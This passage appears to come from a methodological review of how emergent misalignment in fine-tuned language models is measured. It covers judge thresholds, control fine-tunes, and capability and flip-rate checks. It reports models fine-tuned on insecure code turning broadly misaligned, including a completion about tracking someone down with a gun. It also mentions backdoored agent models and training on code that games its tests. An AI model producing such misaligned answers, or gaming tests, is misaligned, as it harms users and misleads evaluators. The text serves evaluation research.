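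They varied the judge, how they read its score, and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as misaligned.

| Training data | Judge | Score used | Threshold value included | Threshold value excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic taste | GPT-4o mini | Most probable number | 9.62 | 3.72 |
| Aesthetic taste | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88 | 5.88 |
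| Aesthetic taste | GPT-5 mini | Single number | 12.87 | 8.02 |
| Scatological theme | GPT-4o mini | Most probable number | 6.78 | 3.15 |
| Scatological theme | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| Scatological theme | GPT-5 mini | Single number | 7.18 | 5.18 |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Most probable number | 42.00 | 26.87 |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.71 | 32.71 |

For the model trained on aesthetic taste, the rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on how the same answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% from earlier work on a model trained on deliberately misaligned code. Their harmlessly trained model can therefore look slightly better than the model trained on misaligned code or about three times worse.

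The threshold has such a large effect because judges tend to give round scores. When the researchers used the most probable score, many answers received an alignment score of exactly 30, and the choice of whether to count them changed the legal model's rate by 15 points. The paper says this choice also applied to coherence, so answers with a coherence score of exactly 50 may have contributed to the change.

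A weighted average rarely falls exactly on the threshold. Suppose the judge gives each of two answers a 0.6 probability of scoring 30. The remaining probability is on 20 for the first answer and 40 for the second. The weighted scores are then 26 and 34, so the first answer counts as misaligned and the second does not, whichever version of the threshold the researcher uses.

Averaging removes this source of variation but not the differences between judges. With the threshold value excluded, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate for the aesthetic model from 3.72% to 8.02%. The new judge scored both coherence and alignment, so it could have changed both the number of misaligned answers and the number that passed the filter. The paper gives only the final rates, so readers can't separate the two effects. The two judges' weighted scores can't be compared either, because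 GPT-5 mini's probabilities aren't available.

EMERGE's results were much more stable. Its two judges put the eight models in the same order, and their estimates of a model's susceptibility never differed by more than 0.028. Domingues and colleagues also tried fifteen combinations of coherence thresholds (30, 50 and 70) and alignment thresholds (from 10 to 50). No combination changed the order by more than one swap between neighbouring models, and all the swaps were among four models with similar scores. EMERGE uses weighted scores, has a separate grading guide for each behaviour, and averages over thousands of prompts instead of eight, which may explain some of this stability.

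This is good evidence that the exact coherence threshold doesn't determine which models look worst in EMERGE. It is weaker evidence about the selection problem, because even the lowest threshold discards some answers.

Gupta and colleagues recommend using weighted scores, stating clearly whether a score equal to the threshold counts, and treating misalignment rates as relative measures. Using the same judge throughout makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it can't correct for the filter removing more answers from some models than from others.

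### Coherent answers in the wrong style

Some answers receive low alignment scores even though they are intelligible and don't show a general turn towards misconduct. Hao and Andrews found many of these when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets and asked each resulting model 48 questions, 15 times each. Models trained to produce database queries or structured data sometimes replied to ordinary questions in those formats, and the judge, using the standard prompt, counted the replies as misaligned. The model trained on fiction drifted into storytelling, and the one trained on finance gave poor medical advice.

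When Hao and Andrews told the judge what each model's training data contained and asked it to count only a broad shift in character, the misalignment rates fell. They checked samples by hand and found that the new prompt removed the irrelevant cases. A judge given this prompt could also dismiss some real misconduct as a matter of style, and Hao and Andrews don't report how often that happened.

Domingues and colleagues cite a related finding from Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) that misalignment rates depend heavily on the format of the response.

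In a reply to Hao and Andrews, a researcher on the original emergent misalignment study argued that such errors matter less when the question is whether a model is misaligned at all. Someone can read the answers and find clear cases, and a rate of 15% instead of 5% may not change the conclusion. The errors matter much more when a study claims that one model is more misaligned than another, because the difference may come from answers that only imitate the training data.

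The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* proposes separately recording problems such as repetition, irrelevance, refusals, unrequested code and loss of capability, on the grounds that a model can be coherent without behaving like a normal assistant.

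## Control fine-tunes: separating bad content from the effects of any fine-tuning

An experimenter can use a control fine-tune to find out how much of a change comes from bad content and how much from fine-tuning itself. EMERGE does this for each of its datasets. For models trained to write insecure code, the usual control is a model trained the same way on secure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on code with security holes and, separately, on secure code. They count a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scores significantly lower on alignment than its secure-code version.

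### Thirteen models and two kinds of code

Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models with LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples, in 43 steps with a batch size of 128, and repeated the training with a second random seed. To measure alignment, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences, sampled three completions of each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). When completing a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

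Only two of the twelve open models showed the effect on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's insecure-code versions scored 3.06 and 4.42 points below its secure-code versions, and Qwen3-235B's scored 1.02 and 1.21 points below. Three other models showed it on only one seed.

The direction of the difference can change between runs. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code version scored 0.33 points lower on one seed and 0.37 points higher on the other, and the second difference was nominally significant (p = 0.038). The test may also overstate significance, because it appears to treat three completions of the same sentence as independent. The DeepSeek result is about ten times larger, so neither problem casts doubt on it.

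### What the subtraction removes

Let S be the starting model's alignment score. Suppose that training on any code lowers the score by c, for example because the model's completions become confused. Training on insecure code may cause further damage, which lowers the score by b, and a real change in conduct, which lowers it by m. Then

secure-code score = S − c,

insecure-code score = S − c − b − m,

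and the difference between them is b + m.

Subtracting the secure-code model's score from the insecure-code model's score removes the effect of code training in general. If a model starts at 9.0 and any code training lowers its score by 1.0 point, the secure-code version scores 8.0. If the insecure-code version scores 6.0, it has fallen by 3.0 points, but only 2.0 of those come from the insecurity of the code. A researcher who compared it only with the starting model would attribute the whole fall to the bad content.

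Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on two kinds of code, secure and insecure. Qwen3-235B's alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 93.1 before this training, 82.1 after training on secure code and 61.0 after training on insecure code. The secure-code control therefore showed about a third of the 32-point fall seen with insecure code.

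Subtracting the control's effect also changes one of Schreiber and Goldstein's own findings. Models with higher initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but initial alignment barely predicted the difference in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (−0.15). The researchers acknowledge that the first correlation may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning of any kind, and models with higher starting scores also have more room to fall.

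### What the subtraction cannot remove

The difference still contains b, the damage that comes only from learning bad answers. The two cases below have identical scores but opposite explanations.

| | Mostly misconduct | Mostly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Loss from any code training (c) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Secure-code version | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Damage from insecure code only (b) | 0.0 | 1.5 |
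| Change in conduct (m) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Insecure-code version | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ability tests on all three models would help tell these cases apart. In the first case, the two fine-tuned versions should have similar ability scores. In the second, the insecure-code version should do worse, if the tests cover the ability it has lost.

The calculation also assumes that c is the same for both kinds of code, which may not be true. A chat model probably writes fairly secure code already, so training on more of it may change the weights less than training on insecure code does. If c is 1.0 for the secure-code version and 1.6 for the insecure-code version, the difference between them includes an extra 0.6 that looks like an effect of bad content.

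A model fine-tuned on bad content and its control may learn different amounts even if both get the same number of training steps. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as a model's error on its training data fell. They also trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Good answers are therefore not always a neutral control, but the comparison still shows that worse answers had an additional effect.

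Differences in the form of the training data, such as length, can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the length of the training answers largely explained this. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could be made misaligned again. Length could also confound the secure-code control if secure programs are longer than insecure ones because they include extra checks.

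Another control can address part of b. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that in the first study of emergent misalignment, the effect was absent both in models trained on secure code and in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching models also learn to write code with security holes, so if that practice damaged a model enough to produce misconduct, they should misbehave too. The absence of misconduct is evidence that the apparent intent behind the code matters, not just the code's quality. Schreiber and Goldstein used only the secure-code control.

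### When the control is damaged too

The difference between a model fine-tuned on bad content and its control can be small because neither changed or because both changed a great deal. Costa and Vicente's coherence scores include examples of both. They also fine-tuned a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but excluded it from their main analysis.

| Model | Start | Secure code | Insecure code | Secure minus insecure |
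|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 | 20.7 |

The differences are small for both GPT-4o and Qwen3, but GPT-4o remained coherent while Qwen3 lost about half of its score under either kind of training. Reporting only the last column would hide this.

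Both DeepSeek versions, the insecure-code one and the control, answered most of the open-ended questions with code, and only 18 of the insecure-code version's 240 answers could be scored for alignment. Costa and Vicente excluded the model because the control was damaged almost as badly. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 is one of the two open models, along with Qwen3-235B, in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment.

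This doesn't refute Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because Costa and Vicente updated the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 128, so their models took many more training steps and may have suffered more damage. But Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek control also had problems. It gave misaligned completions 22% of the time with no special instructions, and 60% to 64% of the time when the system prompt mentioned secure or insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can obscure harm from secure-code training. The remedy is to report the starting, control and misbehaving models' scores separately, as well as the difference.

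Costa and Vicente tested this with 228 MMLU questions. None of the four models in their main analysis showed a statistically detectable loss after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 each scored about 2.3 points lower, and Qwen3.5 scored higher. The test was too small to rule out moderate damage. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval for a 2.3-point drop would run from a loss of about 6.4 points to a gain of 1.8. Still, Qwen3's coherence fell by almost 48 points, far more than its MMLU score, so its incoherent answers did not reflect an equally large loss of knowledge.

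Costa and Vicente also had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times while playing each of 100 characters, and measured how consistently it repeated its answers. Consistency fell by an average of 60% in the secure-code versions and 75% in the insecure-code versions, so most of the loss occurred even with secure code, but the insecure code added to it. They interpret the extra loss as damage to the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which MMLU doesn't test.

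### Task performance is not general ability

Schreiber and Goldstein's paper and its appendices contain no general ability scores, such as results on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. The paper does say that stopping the training early preserves an average of 93% of "task performance", which a reader could easily mistake for a capability result. The task in question is writing insecure code. The researchers measure progress on it with a security score for code written in response to held-out prompts:

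progress = (initial score − current score)/(initial score − final score) × 100%.

If a model's code scores 90 for security before training, 18 partway through and 10 at the end, the model had made 90% of its progress towards writing insecure code when it scored 18. A high percentage means that the model has learned the bad habit, but its code might not run. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which scores models trained on the same kind of data, tells its judge that incorrect code is fine because only the security holes matter.

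For models trained on bad medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein measure progress by the fall in training error, which doesn't test general ability.

### The order in which changes appear

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model about eight times during training. For every run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the latest saved version whose alignment was not significantly worse than the control's.

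| Model and seed | Last "safe" step, of about 40 | Progress in learning insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |

The paper concludes that models master the insecure code first and become broadly misaligned only with further training. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose alignment on the first seed stayed close to the control's until step 8 and then fell sharply.

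The method tends to place the start of misalignment too late, because it treats the last saved version without a statistically significant fall in alignment as safe. Suppose alignment has fallen at four saved versions before the final one, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each fall. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and the method would then label a misaligned version safe.

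The order also depends on the training data. When trained on bad medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, and on average the last safe version came when training error had completed only 38.6% of its fall. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and their questions about harm and safety.

The researchers didn't test general ability at any of these points, so nobody knows where a loss of it would fit into this sequence. The control had the same number of steps, so prolonged training alone can't explain the late misalignment. But prolonged training on insecure code might damage ability and behavior together. The GPT-4o evidence has the same gap. OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate versions, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the tendency to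 write insecure code. A lower learning rate would probably also reduce any general damage.

### Two readings of TruthfulQA

The closest thing to an ability test in Schreiber and Goldstein's results is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The 19.5-point decline they report for GPT-4o is the difference between its two fine-tuned versions. The starting model scored 75.5%, the secure-code version (the control) 83.0% and the insecure-code version 63.5%. Measured the usual way, against the starting model, training on insecure code lowered the score by 12.0 points. The other 7.5 points come from the control's improvement.

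Some researchers treat TruthfulQA as a measure of knowledge or general performance. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) averages TruthfulQA scores with those from two other benchmarks, and *Safetywashing* (2024) found that chat models' scores on it correlated 81.2% with their general capability. If the test does measure knowledge, GPT-4o may have forgotten facts.

Schreiber and Goldstein instead interpret a lower score as dishonesty spreading from code to ordinary questions. The original *TruthfulQA* paper (2021) supports their view by saying that the questions need no specialised knowledge and target falsehoods that models learn by imitating people. It also predicted that making models bigger was unlikely to solve this problem. The later correlation between scores and capability counts against that prediction, but it describes differences between models, so it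 can't show why one model's score fell after a particular kind of training.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which states what it believes. A test that checks only the facts therefore can't show whether a false answer comes from ignorance or dishonesty. Conversely, *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses MMLU, normally a test of knowledge, to measure truthfulness. Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or outdated, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

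The control's score rose 7.5 points, although training on secure code is unlikely to have taught GPT-4o anything about knuckles. This suggests that the score depends on something besides knowledge, perhaps caution or a preference for certain kinds of answer. The same thing could also lower the score. Costa and Vicente's GPT-4o, which was also trained on insecure code, lost only about 2.3 points on MMLU, so a broad loss of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the 12-point fall. But that was a separate fine-tuned model, and the MMLU test was small.

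Among the open models, TruthfulQA scores fell significantly relative to the control in 13 runs and alignment scores fell significantly in 7, but only 5 runs showed both drops. The two tests therefore don't measure the same change. If the extra TruthfulQA losses came from forgetting, the affected models should also do worse on factual questions that have no popular wrong answer. Testing this on the saved models would take little compute.

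### Harmless but odd training data

Secure code closely matches insecure code, but a researcher may also want to test the effect of training data that is strange but harmless. The two Llama 3.1 models that Gupta and colleagues used in their comparison of judges provide such a baseline. They were fine-tuned on data about unpopular aesthetic tastes, which comes from Woodruff (2025), *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, and on scatological data, which follows a blog post by Bostock (2025), *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*

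By the weighted scores, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52% of the second's. These rates are too close to rank the two datasets, especially with only eight questions. They are also similar to some published rates for models trained on harmful data, so a rate of about 5% in a model trained on bad examples is, by itself, weak evidence that their bad content caused the misalignment.

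Woodruff ran further comparisons and concluded that the unpopularity of the tastes caused the misalignment, so this baseline doesn't isolate the effects of fine-tuning itself, even though its content is harmless. A model might learn from such data to disagree with common opinion, which would be a change in conduct and not damage to its abilities. Ordinary preferences in the same format would make a better control.

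The experiment also doesn't show that Llama lost ability. Gupta and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish lost capability from weakened safety training, a change of persona or other explanations. Weakened safety training is a kind of forgetting, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as a case of catastrophic forgetting. But a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without losing its knowledge of subjects like chemistry, in which case its misalignment rate would rise while its MMLU score stayed the same.

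The answers that failed the coherence filter could be a sign of damage, but the paper gives no ability scores for this experiment. Gupta and colleagues' own checklist for causal claims includes ability tests before and after training, as well as the harmless-data control they ran. Comparing MMLU and MT-Bench scores for the starting model and both fine-tuned versions could have shown whether the odd data also lowered general ability.

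## What multiple-choice scores miss: agent tasks, code, changed answers and perplexity

A model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test and still become much worse at tasks that take many steps. For example, in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models to contain a backdoor and compared each with its starting model on MMLU and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In WebShop, the model acts as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It reads a shopper's request, searches a catalogue, opens product pages, picks options such as size and colour, and buys something. The researchers left the backdoor's trigger out of these tests, so the scores measure performance on ordinary work.

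| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change | WebShop before | WebShop after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.43 | 66.61 | −0.82 | 55.33 | 42.39 | −12.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.49 | 73.66 | +0.17 | 46.69 | 47.93 | +1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.40 | 79.26 | −0.14 | 60.14 | 62.11 | +1.97 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.99 | 78.10 | +0.11 | 48.99 | 51.17 | +2.18 |

Llama lost less than a point on MMLU but almost a quarter of its WebShop score. The average WebShop change over the four models is only −1.9 points, so the average alone would hide the one large loss.

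WebShop has 500 test tasks. The score is the average mark, from 0 to 100, that the environment gives for the final purchase. An agent that buys nothing gets zero, but one that buys the right kind of product in the wrong colour can get part of the mark, so the score is not the share of tasks completed successfully.

Llama's WebShop loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages would vary most if every task scored either 0 or 100. Even then, the standard error of the difference, calculated without pairing the results by task, would be about 3.1 points, less than a quarter of the loss. The other three models' gains are smaller than that standard error, so they may be noise. Llama's MMLU loss is very small but probably also real, since the full test has about 14,000 questions.

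The two tests ask for different things. Dai and colleagues scored MMLU by the likelihood of the four answer letters, so Llama didn't have to write anything. In WebShop, it could write up to 100 replies per task, and each had to contain a command that the shop could carry out. An agent that often gets the form of the command wrong may never reach the checkout. Let q be the share of tasks that end in a purchase and r the average mark for those purchases. Then

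score = q × r.

If Llama's purchases were as good as before, q must have fallen by 23%, for example from 90% of tasks to 69%. This is plausible because Llama 3.1 also failed to keep to the answer format in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but the table would look the same if the model had bought worse products. The number of tasks that ended without a purchase would help distinguish these explanations.

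Dai and colleagues conclude that the models largely kept their general knowledge and that the effect of fine-tuning on interactive tasks varies between models. The results support this, but they come from one fine-tuned copy of each model, so they don't show that Llama is generally more fragile than Qwen.

### How small errors build up over many steps

A slight loss of reliability can also cause a large loss on a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake. The probability that it completes t steps is then

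p^t.

With 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks. With 98%, it completes only 67%. A loss of one point per step has become a loss of 15 points on the whole task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same assumptions to calculate the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 98% accuracy, that length falls to about 34 steps, so a one-point loss in accuracy roughly halves the length of task the agent can handle.

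By a rough calculation, a small loss of accuracy at each step could explain Llama's lower WebShop score. If the scores were success rates and every task took ten steps, a fall in accuracy per step from 94.3% to 91.8% would be enough. With 20 steps, the fall would be from 97.1% to 95.8%. We can't compare these figures directly with the MMLU change, because answering an exam question and choosing the next click are different skills.

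Real agents don't meet either assumption. The formula is too pessimistic for agents that go back and correct mistakes, and too optimistic for those that make more mistakes after the first one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, stays in the agent's working notes and distorts later steps that rely on it. The final result can then be wrong even if it is consistent with those notes.

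*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this effect with a deliberately simple task. The researchers gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the tasks. The researchers then varied the number of errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors those answers contained, the more the models made on later turns. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show this effect.

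If a fine-tuned model makes slightly more mistakes, its success rate may fall further than p^t predicts, because each mistake makes others more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It suggests that attempts tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. The spread of agent-test scores before and after fine-tuning is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

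### What a coding test checks

Coding benchmarks also require the model to produce something that works. A typical benchmark, such as HumanEval, runs the model's program against unit tests and gives credit only if it passes them all. Each unit test supplies an input and checks the output. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, one test might supply 3, 9 and 7 and check that the program returns 9, while another might use only negative numbers. The benchmark hides the tests so that the model can't write a program that just returns the expected outputs.

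Models usually write code with some randomness, so papers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n attempts at a task passed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single attempt this is just c/n.

Unit tests check only the inputs someone thought to include, so insecure code can pass them. For example, a program that looks up a customer by name might paste the name straight into a database command. It returns the right record for ordinary names, so it passes tests that use them. But someone who types database code instead of a name may be able to read other customers' records.

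*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the language model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, which checked that they reassembled valid messages correctly but not that they rejected bad ones. Of the 25 attacks on the programs that gave a clear result, 22 succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions included the rule for handling them.

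Repairing code until it passes its tests can even make it less secure. In the same study, attacks on one kind of web program written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with and 42% of the time when it did, even though the programs written with tests passed all the functional tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls repairs "silent failures" when they pass the available tests but leave or introduce a weakness. To find such weaknesses, *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a separate set of exploit tests, each designed to trigger one specific fault.

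So a model trained on insecure code can score high on HumanEval and still have learned the bad habit. A high score also doesn't show that the model's general ability has survived, because coding is the subject of the training. Training on thousands of working but insecure programs might raise the score by giving the model useful practice at writing Python, or lower it by making the model careless about logic as well as security, and neither change would reflect general ability. Domingues and colleagues' exclusion rule would drop coding tests for such a model but keep tests such as science questions or instruction-following.

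The name of a benchmark doesn't always show what a study measured with it. *Inoculation Prompting* tested its insecure-code models on problems from APPS and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks that come with unit tests. But the researchers used only their security judge, not the unit tests, so the results don't measure whether the code worked.

A different 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on code that games its tests instead of solving the problem, and evaluated them on MBPP. If a model has learned to produce whatever output a visible test expects, passing that test no longer indicates ability, and only tests the model hasn't seen can show whether it solved the problem.

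### Toxic comments and HumanEval

A coding test is more informative when the bad examples contain no code. In an experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 2,000 hostile or offensive public comments. The control was 2,000 harmless comments of nearly the same length. They ran each model on HumanEval five times and checked its programs with Bandit, a security scanner, and Pylint, a more general checker for Python code.

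The table shows the results for Llama. The last column adds the rates of warnings from the two checkers.

| Training comments | Passes through the data | Passed at first attempt (%) | Passed within ten attempts (%) | Warnings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 48.54 | 80.49 | 14.41 |
| Harmless | 1 | 43.78 | 78.78 | 14.91 |
| Toxic | 1 | 41.59 | 78.05 | 18.44 |
| Harmless | 8 | 46.10 | 77.32 | 15.52 |
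| Toxic | 8 | 53.41 | 83.29 | 20.32 |
| Toxic | 16 | 51.34 | 79.51 | 19.39 |

According to the paper's text, fine-tuning left code correctness unchanged or improved it. But one pass through the toxic comments lowered Llama's first-attempt score by 6.95 points, and one pass through the harmless comments lowered it by 4.76. Most of the drop after one pass therefore seems to come from training on comments of any kind, rather than from their toxicity.

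After eight passes, the comparison reverses, with the toxic model scoring 4.87 points above the starting model and 7.31 above its control. It is hard to see why training on insults would improve programming. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and running it five times reduces the noise from random decoding but not from the choice of tasks. The longer runs also used a higher learning rate and larger LoRA matrices, so the extra passes may not explain the reversal. The most cautious reading is that training on comments can change the coding score by several points and that toxicity has no consistent effect on it.

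After one pass of toxic training, Llama's first-attempt score fell by 6.95 points, but its score within ten attempts fell by only 2.44 points, or four tasks. The model could still solve nearly all the tasks it could solve before, but it got them right less often. This reduced reliability could do more harm on a long agent task than a single-answer test would suggest.

A coding score can miss a change in the code's quality. The eight-pass toxic model solved more tasks than the starting model, but its rate of warnings rose from 14.41% to 20.32%. Most of the additional warnings come from Pylint, and not every Pylint warning is a security hole. The rate of Bandit warnings fell slightly after a single pass, from 1.19% to 0.95%. The evidence that the toxic training made the code messier is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the code easier to attack.

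Qwen's HumanEval scores are too strange to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the model solved only 15.85% of tasks at the first attempt and 19.51% within ten, although it specialises in code and has four times as many parameters as Llama. It may have failed so many tasks, even with repeated attempts, because it wrote its answers in a form that the test couldn't run. After 16 passes through the toxic comments, its first-attempt score rose to 23.54%, perhaps only because fine-tuning had changed the layout of its answers.

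### Equal scores, different right answers

Even when a benchmark score stays exactly the same, the model may have changed on many of the questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after fine-tuning, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The capability change is zero, but the result changed on a fifth of the questions. Equal numbers of answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A paired significance test would therefore correctly find no evidence of a net loss, but this doesn't mean fine-tuning left the model unchanged.

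Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied such changes, which they call flips, in compressed models. They tested six ways of storing a model's weights and activations at lower precision on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within one or two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of them, more than 7% of answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a model answering 198 questions from one MMLU subject lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others.

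The gains and losses balance even though, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. When the gap is small, a small disturbance can swap them. For Llama-2-70b-chat on MMLU, the average gap was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change.

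One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model that started with 65 right answers out of 100 would lose about three of them, and about five of its wrong answers would change. The score would stay the same if three of those five changed to the right option. Random guessing would produce fewer than three, but the right option is often the model's second choice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) builds on the same idea and relates the number of changed answers to the number of questions on which the model was nearly undecided.

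This explanation fits compression better than misbehaviour fine-tuning. Compression adds small errors in no particular direction, while bad examples push a model in a definite one, so there is less reason to expect gains and losses to balance after fine-tuning. They could still balance by chance. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice might get 100 more MMLU questions wrong in anatomy and clinical knowledge, but 100 more right in history because it now follows the answer format better. Sorting the changed answers by subject would reveal this, and researchers who saved the result for each question can do it without running the models again.

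A changed answer isn't necessarily damage. Dutta and colleagues distinguish measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, which show how far one model has moved from another. Any distance is undesirable in compression, which is supposed to produce a copy of the original, but fine-tuning a model to misbehave is supposed to change it. If the model still gets 70 questions right, someone who only needs it to be competent may not care whether they are the same 70. But a change in a fifth of the answers is a problem for someone who wants a model organism that differs from its starting model only in the planted fault, even if the score stays the same.

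Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, the test of open-ended conversation, so flips in compressed models can be a sign of damage that accuracy misses. It is unknown whether the same is true after misbehaviour fine-tuning, since the new habits could also cause flips. Comparing the flip rate with that of a control fine-tune would help tell the two causes apart.

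Dutta and colleagues' flip rates exclude changes from one wrong option to another, and counting these would raise their MMLU figures by 43%. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make decisions, counts every change in the top option, so its rates aren't comparable with theirs. It also measures the background rate of changes by rerunning the uncompressed model, as Kübler and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. The same check is worth making before attributing changed answers to fine-tuning.

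### Perplexity

Perplexity avoids right and wrong answers altogether. The researcher takes a text that the model didn't write, and records the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

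A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of e^2.00, or 7.39. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.39 tokens. If fine-tuning raises the loss to 2.05, perplexity rises to 7.77. An increase of 0.05 in the loss raises perplexity by about 5%, whatever the starting value.

The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything, and even a modest collection of documents supplies many thousands of tokens. It also lacks the score ceiling that makes easy benchmarks insensitive. Both models must split text into tokens the same way, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its starting model's tokenizer.

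Perplexity results depend heavily on the text used to measure them. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how Wikipedia edits shape language models' values, gives a clear example, although its models were not trained to misbehave. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on animal-welfare content and another on control content, then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text.

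| Model | Animal-welfare text | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal-welfare content | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on control content | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The first fine-tuned model seems far better than its starting model on animal-welfare text and slightly worse on control text, where its perplexity is about 4% higher. The researchers reasonably describe the 4% increase as essentially no change. Neither figure alone is enough to determine whether fine-tuning damaged the model, and the large improvement mainly shows that it learned its training material.

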